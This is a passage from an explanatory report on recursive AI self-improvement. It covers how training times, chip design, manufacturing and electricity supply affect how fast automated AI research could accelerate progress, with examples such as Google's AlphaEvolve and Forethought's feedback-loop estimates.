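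Better methods can shorten training runs. If they reduce the compute needed by a factor of 30, a company could use a threefold gain to cut a two-month run to 20 days and the remaining tenfold gain to make the model more capable. Efficiency gains used to save time don't improve the model, so progress accelerates more slowly. Forethought estimates that if training took no time, software would have to double about five times before the pace of progress doubled. With training time included, the laboratory needs a sixth doubling to make training twice as fast.

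That delay is small, but the estimate assumes that training gets shorter as research approaches full automation. Forethought also modelled AI suddenly taking over all the research while training still takes 100 days and software progress is already about ten times as fast as today. The table shows how many months the model then takes to reach infinity.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace, before counting training | No training time | First run of 30 days | First run of 100 days |
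|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

A 30-day run makes the acceleration take about twice as long, and a 100-day run more than three times as long. These ratios are more useful than the dates, because Forethought presents the work as a rough research note. The model still reaches infinity because it adds new training a little at a time, so the AI researchers never have to wait for a run to finish. Ord's theorem would rule out reaching infinity if training had a minimum length.

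A laboratory could avoid some of the waiting by improving a model it has already trained. For example, it could write better prompts, give the model better tools, make it cheaper to run, or train it further on particular tasks. According to OpenAI, its unreleased mathematics model had resolved more than 100 open problems less than four weeks after its training began, so a run can bring large gains quickly. If OpenAI started from an existing model, this shows how much a company can achieve without a complete new run. Chan and colleagues think such methods might avoid long training runs, but consider it unclear how far they can go.

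Some of the time is harder to save. Training adjusts a model's weights in a long series of steps, and each step starts from the result of the one before. Adding chips shortens a step only while there is work left to divide among them, and each calculation still takes a chip some time. Large experiments and tests of the finished model also have minimum lengths. Forecasts depend heavily on how close current runs are to such a minimum, and Ord suggests that governments could require leading companies to report their generation times.

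### Chess ratings and the choice of scale

Whether progress looks linear or explosive also depends on the measure used. In 2018 the computer scientist Ed Felten used chess to question Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow from machines that design machines. He noted on the blog of CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton University, that the ratings of chess programs had risen in almost a straight line for more than 30 years, although computing power and the efficiency of chess algorithms had both grown exponentially.

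Felten then asked what would happen if designing machines were like playing chess. Each doubling of a machine's intelligence would add only a fixed amount to its ability to design the next machine. Intelligence would grow at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, reaching about T × log T after a time T, which is only slightly faster than linear growth. He found such diminishing returns very plausible, but accepted that nobody could be sure.

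The straight line comes partly from the chess rating scale, Elo, which is logarithmic, so every additional 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten. Ord argues that this makes it unclear whether progress in chess is better described as linear or exponential.

Felten's conclusion depends on which of these scales determines how fast a machine can design its successor. Suppose design ability also had an Elo rating, and ten doublings of computing power raised it from 2,000 to 3,000. If design speed rises in proportion to the rating, the machine designs 1.5 times as fast. If it rises in proportion to the odds, the machine designs 316 times as fast. Even 316 is less than the 1,024-fold increase in computing power, so progress might still slow down. Chess programs do not design anything, so the chess record cannot show which scale applies. Felten's example is therefore a good reason to reject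 "unquestionably", but it gives little reason to expect linear progress.

The Epoch Capabilities Index has a similar property. Each doubling of training compute adds about 4.5 points, so a company whose compute grew exponentially could gain a steady 15 points a year. A reader who saw only the straight line could easily underestimate the growth in compute behind it.

Switching between a quantity and its logarithm can change the shape of a curve, but not whether it reaches infinity by a given date, because if a quantity grows past every limit, so does its logarithm. With other pairs of measures, one can reach infinity while the other stays finite. For example, if an AI system fails at one task in 100, then one in 1,000, and then never, its reliability rises from 99% to 99.9% and then to 100%, but its average time between failures becomes infinite.

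Ord compares METR's time horizon to this second measure. An AI with an infinite time horizon would never fail at the kinds of computer task in METR's test, however long they were. It could still be poor at learning from a few examples, or at work outside the test.

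## Applying AI to chips and energy

In the equation L = C × A, better software raises A, which is how efficiently AI researchers use compute. AI could also raise C, the amount of compute, by helping engineers design better chips, make more of them and supply them with electricity. These gains arrive more slowly because the chips and energy infrastructure have to be built before they can support more AI researchers.

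### Four routes to more compute

| Route | How a gain becomes more AI labour | Delay | Physical work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better chip designs | Each new chip runs more AI researchers | 18 to 24 months to design, then many months to produce in quantity | Making and testing the chips |
| Better manufacturing processes | Existing factories make better chips, or more of them | Months for a small change, decades for a new kind of chip-printing machine | Trial production, new equipment |
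| More chip factories | Laboratories can buy more chips | Years | Construction, machinery, materials |
| More electricity | Data centres can run more chips | Years for a large power station | Power stations and transmission lines |

Progress on one route may be worth little without progress on another. If a data centre has space and money for more chips but no spare electricity, its compute depends on two numbers:

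*compute = electricity supply × performance per watt*

A data centre with 100 megawatts of power can run 100,000 chips if each draws one kilowatt, including cooling. If a new chip is twice as fast but draws 1.5 kilowatts, the data centre can run only about 67,000 of them, so its compute rises by a third instead of doubling. A new chip factory would not increase compute at this site, because the limit is power.

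Google's chip designers already work under this constraint. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) reviews five generations of TPUs, Google's own AI chips, and reports that electricity for new data centres is now so limited that performance per watt matters more than performance per dollar of total cost.

### How far chips and power stations resemble aircraft

Like aircraft engineers, chip designers simulate as much as they can but still have to test prototypes. When a company finishes a design, it "tapes out", meaning it sends the design to a factory, then waits for the first chips. If tests reveal a serious fault, the company has to correct the design and wait again, so designers try to catch faults in simulation first.

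Both industries also rely on long chains of suppliers. NVIDIA designs AI chips, TSMC manufactures them, and ASML makes the machines that print the circuits. A better design is of little use if TSMC cannot make it, and TSMC may need a better machine from ASML first.

Certification is a larger obstacle in energy than in chips. No regulator has to approve an AI chip the way aviation authorities approve an airliner, but a nuclear power station needs a licence, and the grid operator has to study the effect of any large new station before connecting it.

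The chip industry also needs more engineers. Huxiu's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026), a Chinese article from an investor's point of view, puts the labour cost of chip design at more than $80 billion a year and reports that about 53% of semiconductor companies struggle to recruit people who know the most advanced design software. AI systems that design chips could directly relieve that shortage.

Using AI to design chips would not remove the wait for manufacturing. If a chip takes 21 months to design and nine to manufacture, an AI that designed it instantly would cut the total from 30 months to nine. Faster design alone could therefore let the industry complete this cycle at most 3.3 times as often.

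### Three loops: software, chip technology and chip production

Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill set out three feedback loops in Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025):

- In the *software* loop, AI improves algorithms, training data and other methods, which produces better AI.
- In the *chip technology* loop, AI takes over the research of companies such as NVIDIA, TSMC and ASML. Existing factories then make better chips, which run and train better AI. This loop covers both chip designs and manufacturing processes.
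- In the *chip production* loop, AI and robots build and run more chip factories, and even mine and transport the raw materials.

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill expect AI to automate AI research first, then chip research, then chip production. An AI company can watch its own researchers at work and test their ideas on its own computers. Chip research relies more on physical experiments and on specialised knowledge that senior researchers pass on to apprentices, and few of these people work at AI companies. Huxiu similarly notes that most real chip designs, which could serve as training data, never leave the companies that made them. Production would come last because it needs advanced robots, and robotics has progressed slowly.

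Each loop has its own returns to research effort, r. Forethought bases its initial estimate of r for chip technology on the industry's history, then adjusts it in several steps.

| Step | r |
|---|---|
| Past doublings of computing power per dollar for each doubling of all hardware research inputs | about 5 |
| Include only the part due to researchers' thinking, assumed to be 60% of inputs | about 3 |
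| Allow for better chips being used to train more capable AI, as well as to run more of it | about 6 |
| Allow for the easiest ideas running out | about 4 |
| Allow for the limits of present chip technology | lower, but still above 1 |

The third step is the least certain because it doubles r based on a rough judgement of how much more capable the AI would become. Without that step, the same proportional cut for lost easy ideas would leave r at about 2, still above 1. That conclusion depends, however, on researchers being able to make progress without a matching increase in laboratories and test production.

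The estimates for the three loops have very different foundations.

| Loop | Main delay | r | Basis | Chance that it accelerates alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a model | 1.2 (range 0.4 to 3.6) | Past efficiency gains, adjusted | about 50% |
| Chip technology | Many months to change factories and print chips | about 4, less an allowance for limits | Past computing power per dollar, adjusted | about 65% |
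| Chip production | Years to build factories | above 1, no figure given | Argument about robots that build robots | about 80% |

Forethought is most confident about production, although it has the least direct evidence there. It argues that twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, so output at least doubles when inputs double. If the robots also improve their own design, output more than doubles. Scarce raw materials could weaken this effect, although in the past innovation has more than made up for scarcity. The reasoning is sound for robots that can do every job in the supply chain, but no such robots exist.

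Forethought estimates a 75% chance that software and chip technology together would accelerate, and about a 90% chance for all three loops together. If the first two loops were independent, the chance that at least one would accelerate on its own would already be 82.5%. The 75% estimate makes sense because the same failure could affect both loops. For example, if greater intelligence turned out to be of little help in research, every loop would be weaker. These percentages exclude regulation, conflict and other human obstacles.

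The loops that Forethought considers most likely to accelerate are the slowest. In one of its scenarios, software improves rapidly by a factor of about 1,000 and then slows, and chips and factories start a second acceleration later. In another, software and chip research never accelerate by themselves, and progress begins at roughly the pace of 2020 to 2024 until factories built by robots speed it up.

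### Two fading loops that accelerate together

A weak feedback loop in one field can strengthen a weak loop in another. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which research and automation in one field make research in other fields more productive.

Suppose software and chips each have an r of 0.6. If AI improves only software, doubling the research effort makes software about 1.5 times as efficient. The laboratory can then run 1.5 times as many AI researchers, but it needs twice as many to keep up the pace, so progress fades. The same happens if AI improves only chips. If AI improves both, software that is 1.5 times as efficient runs on chips that are 1.5 times as powerful, so the laboratory can run about 2.3 times as many AI researchers, which is more than the doubling it needs.

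The table uses Jones's equation with λ = 0.6 and β = 1 in both fields, and the first doubling takes a year in every case. The table leaves out the time needed to manufacture chips.

| What AI improves | Combined r | Each doubling, against the one before | Fifth doubling | First five together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software only | 0.6 | 1.32 times as long | 36 months | 9.4 years |
| Chips only | 0.6 | 1.32 times as long | 36 months | 9.4 years |
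| Both | 1.2 | 0.87 times as long | 7 months | 3.9 years |

Adding the two values of r works here because both technologies increase the same workforce, which does research in both fields. Other arrangements need a more general rule. Suppose better software speeds up only chip research, and better chips speed up only software research. If each doubling of software leads to 1.5 doublings of chip performance, and each doubling of chip performance leads to 0.8 doublings of software, then one doubling of software eventually leads to another 1.2 (1.5 × 0.8). Progress accelerates even though neither field directly speeds up its own research.

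In general, growth accelerates if an improvement passes through all the links between fields and comes back larger than it started, after allowing for ideas becoming harder to find in each field. Cunningham and colleagues express this condition mathematically by putting the strength of every link into a matrix. The condition holds if the matrix's dominant eigenvalue, which measures how much the links amplify one another overall, is above 1.

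*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, applies the model to the whole economy. This requires three inputs: labour's share of income, how quickly ideas become harder to find in each technology, and the share of tasks AI has automated in each sector. If AI automated the same share of tasks in every sector, 8% would double the long-run growth rate and 13% would be enough for explosive growth. Automating a task in chip research has about ten times the effect of automating one in the production of ordinary goods, because returns to hardware research have been so high.

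In one simulation, AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, and growth becomes infinite within six years.

These thresholds are low because the model assumes that more AI labour on the automated tasks can always partly make up for slow human work on the others. If AI does 13% of a job, a thousandfold increase in AI labour raises output about 2.5-fold under this assumption. If the other 87% instead took as long as before, output could rise by at most 15%.

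Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that such bottlenecks matter, though fast enough automation can offset them. Near the threshold, explosive growth might still take many decades. The 13% figure is therefore more useful for comparing sectors than for predicting when growth will explode. The result about linked fields does not depend on the 13% figure.

### Revenue that pays for more chips

Revenue from better models also links these fields, because it pays for more compute and data. Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that this already happens at individual AI companies. It can happen even without noticeably affecting the wider economy.

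The loop can matter even if it is weak on its own. Suppose 1% more compute and data makes a model 0.4% more capable, and each 1% gain in capability brings in 1.5% more revenue. If spending rises in line with revenue, an initial 1% increase leads to a further 0.6% increase, and the effect fades. But Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition for acceleration in which the strengths of the different loops add up. If the software loop contributes 0.5 on the same scale, the total is 1.1, which is enough for acceleration. Revenue also pays for experiments and for running AI researchers, which adds to the total.

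This example assumes that a company can buy more chips without pushing up their price, which is reasonable for a single company but much less so for the whole industry. If every AI company doubled its spending while factories made only 20% more chips, the price of each chip would rise by two-thirds. Higher prices give manufacturers a reason to build factories, but the extra chips arrive years later.

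The world's stock of AI compute has doubled every seven months since 2022, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. Investors who expect future profits paid for part of this growth, so it doesn't show how strong the loop would be if companies had to buy chips from their sales revenue.

### Gains already in use

Google provides the best-documented examples of AI improving the hardware it runs on. Its agent AlphaEvolve uses language models to propose computer programs, scores each one automatically, and builds on the best. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), one of these programs helps assign work to machines in Google's data centres. By May 2025, the program had been in use for more than a year and recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources worldwide.

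A 0.7% gain in compute is valuable for a company of Google's size, but small compared with the industry's growth. A company whose compute doubles every seven months gains that much in about two days.

AlphaEvolve made one of the calculations used to train Google's Gemini models 23% faster, which cut the training time by 1%. The calculation therefore took up only about 5% of the training time, so no speedup of it could have saved more than that. Halving the training time would take 69 separate improvements of 1% each. But the work took days of automated experiments instead of weeks of experts' time, so Google could attempt many more such improvements.

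*KernelEvolve* (2025) describes a similar system at Meta, an agent that writes the low-level code for running AI models on different kinds of chip, including Meta's own. In production, where it was used to train and run advertising models, the agent's code was between 1.2 and 17 times as fast as standard versions. As with Gemini, a large gain in one calculation can mean a small gain for the whole model. For hardware, the most important effect may be that AI can write code for a new chip soon after it arrives, which would shorten the delay before laboratories can use it.

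None of these gains needs a new factory, because they help existing chips do more. They belong to the software loop, even though companies often present them as hardware progress.

AI has also changed the chips themselves. AlphaEvolve found unnecessary bits in a heavily optimised arithmetic circuit, and Google's engineers included the simpler version in a forthcoming TPU after checking that it still worked correctly. By May 2026, Google's engineers were regularly using AlphaEvolve to help design the next generation of TPUs, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026). Google has not published how much faster or cheaper the new chips are as a result.

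An older Google system, AlphaChip, helped lay out the components of three generations of TPUs. Tom's Hardware's *AI is starting to out-design chip engineers in narrow areas* also reports that companies have taped out more than 100 commercial chips using an AI tool from Synopsys, a maker of design software. Synopsys says the tool reduces power use by up to 25%.

Researchers at Berkeley used AlphaEvolve to design rules for which data a processor should keep in its cache. In two days they found a rule that made the processor 5.3% faster on Google's own workloads than the best previous rule did. On an older test that many engineers had already worked on, they needed 18 days to gain 0.9%. The tests are too different to compare precisely, but diminishing returns would produce the same pattern. Sagar Karandikar, one of the researchers, stresses that people still supplied new ideas and a lot of guidance.

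### Claims about faster chip design

OpenAI's Jalapeño chip, designed with Broadcom to run trained models, taped out after about nine months, according to Huxiu, compared with the usual 18 to 24. If AI were responsible for the whole difference, it would have cut design time by at least half. But the schedule alone is not enough to determine how much AI contributed, because Broadcom has long experience designing chips for other companies, and a chip with a narrow purpose may take less time anyway.

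Suppliers of chip-design software make stronger claims. Cadence announced in June 2026 that its agent had reached "Level 5" autonomy, but one of its directors said this applied to one limited domain. Tom's Hardware's *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* found that every reported speed-up came from the suppliers or their customers, who measured different things against different baselines. Older, reliable software still checks each design the agents propose. This makes chip design well suited to AI, much as Lean does for mathematics, although the software cannot check the finished chip.

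In late August, the start-up Architect Labs claimed to have designed a chip almost entirely with AI. Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon* reports the claim but notes that human engineers still generally decide what a chip should do and how it should work.

A complete design can also fall far short of a competitive chip. Kundu's *An AI agent just designed a complete RISC-V CPU from scratch* describes a processor core that an AI agent from the start-up Verkor designed in 12 hours from a 219-word specification. The core's benchmark score is about that of an entry-level laptop processor from 2011. Nobody had manufactured it, and Verkor had tested the design only in simulation, using an academic model of a factory's process.

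### Manufacturing and the electricity grid

AI has done less for factories and power than for chip design. The semiconductor company Substrate used AlphaEvolve to speed up its simulations of lithography, the printing of circuits onto silicon. The simulations now run several times as fast, so engineers can study larger designs before trying them out. Google DeepMind does not report any increase in chip output.

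Grid operators must constantly decide how much each power station should generate to meet demand cheaply without overloading the lines. Google applied AlphaEvolve to this problem and raised the share of cases in which a neural network found a workable answer from 14% to more than 88%. Google DeepMind does not say that any operator uses the improved network on a live grid. Operators need a workable answer every time, so they would still have to check and correct the remaining cases.

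AI also helps researchers look for new materials. The software company Schrödinger used AlphaEvolve to make its molecular simulations about four times as fast. Faster simulations could help researchers find a better catalyst, but people still have to make the catalyst, test it and build a plant that uses it.

### Factories, memory and power

TSMC began building its first factory in Arizona in 2021 and started volume production there in late 2024, about three and a half years later. If AI compute keeps doubling every seven months, it grows 64-fold in that time. Better chips can supply part of the growth, and manufacturers can switch existing factories from other products to AI chips. After that, growth depends more on new factories, which companies must start building years before they need the chips.

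A shortage of memory can limit the supply of AI chips even when factories make enough processors. Each AI chip needs large amounts of fast memory beside it, which other companies make in separate factories. If processor output doubled but memory supply rose by only 20%, manufacturers could complete only 20% more AI chips of the same kind. AI designers might find ways to use less memory, which would be faster than building another memory factory.

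Electricity supply would also have to grow. If an AI company's compute continues to grow 3.3-fold a year while performance per watt doubles every two years, the company's electricity use will rise about 2.3-fold a year. A company that uses one gigawatt today would need about 70 in five years, roughly a seventh of average US electricity consumption. Either compute would have to grow more slowly, or efficiency would have to improve much faster.

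Large power stations take even longer to build than chip factories. At the Vogtle nuclear plant in Georgia, builders poured the first concrete for a new reactor in 2013, and it entered commercial service in 2023. Gas-fired stations are quicker to build, but a developer may have to wait for a turbine and then for a connection to the grid, which may also require new transmission lines. AI could speed up the grid operator's studies of proposed connections, but building the lines would still require workers or capable robots.

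Physics sets a more distant limit. Forethought estimates that chip technology could improve about 100-fold in its present form, and about a million-fold before reaching Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. Only unconventional computers that avoid erasing information could go further. At one doubling every two years, engineers would reach the 100-fold gain in about 13 years and the million-fold gain in about 40. If AI researchers shortened each doubling to six months, these gains would take about 3 and 10 years.

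Forethought also estimates that chip production could grow about 100,000-fold using energy captured on Earth. If the acceleration reached factories and power stations, production could therefore grow a great deal before reaching physical limits, but each doubling would require people or robots to build as much capacity as already existed.
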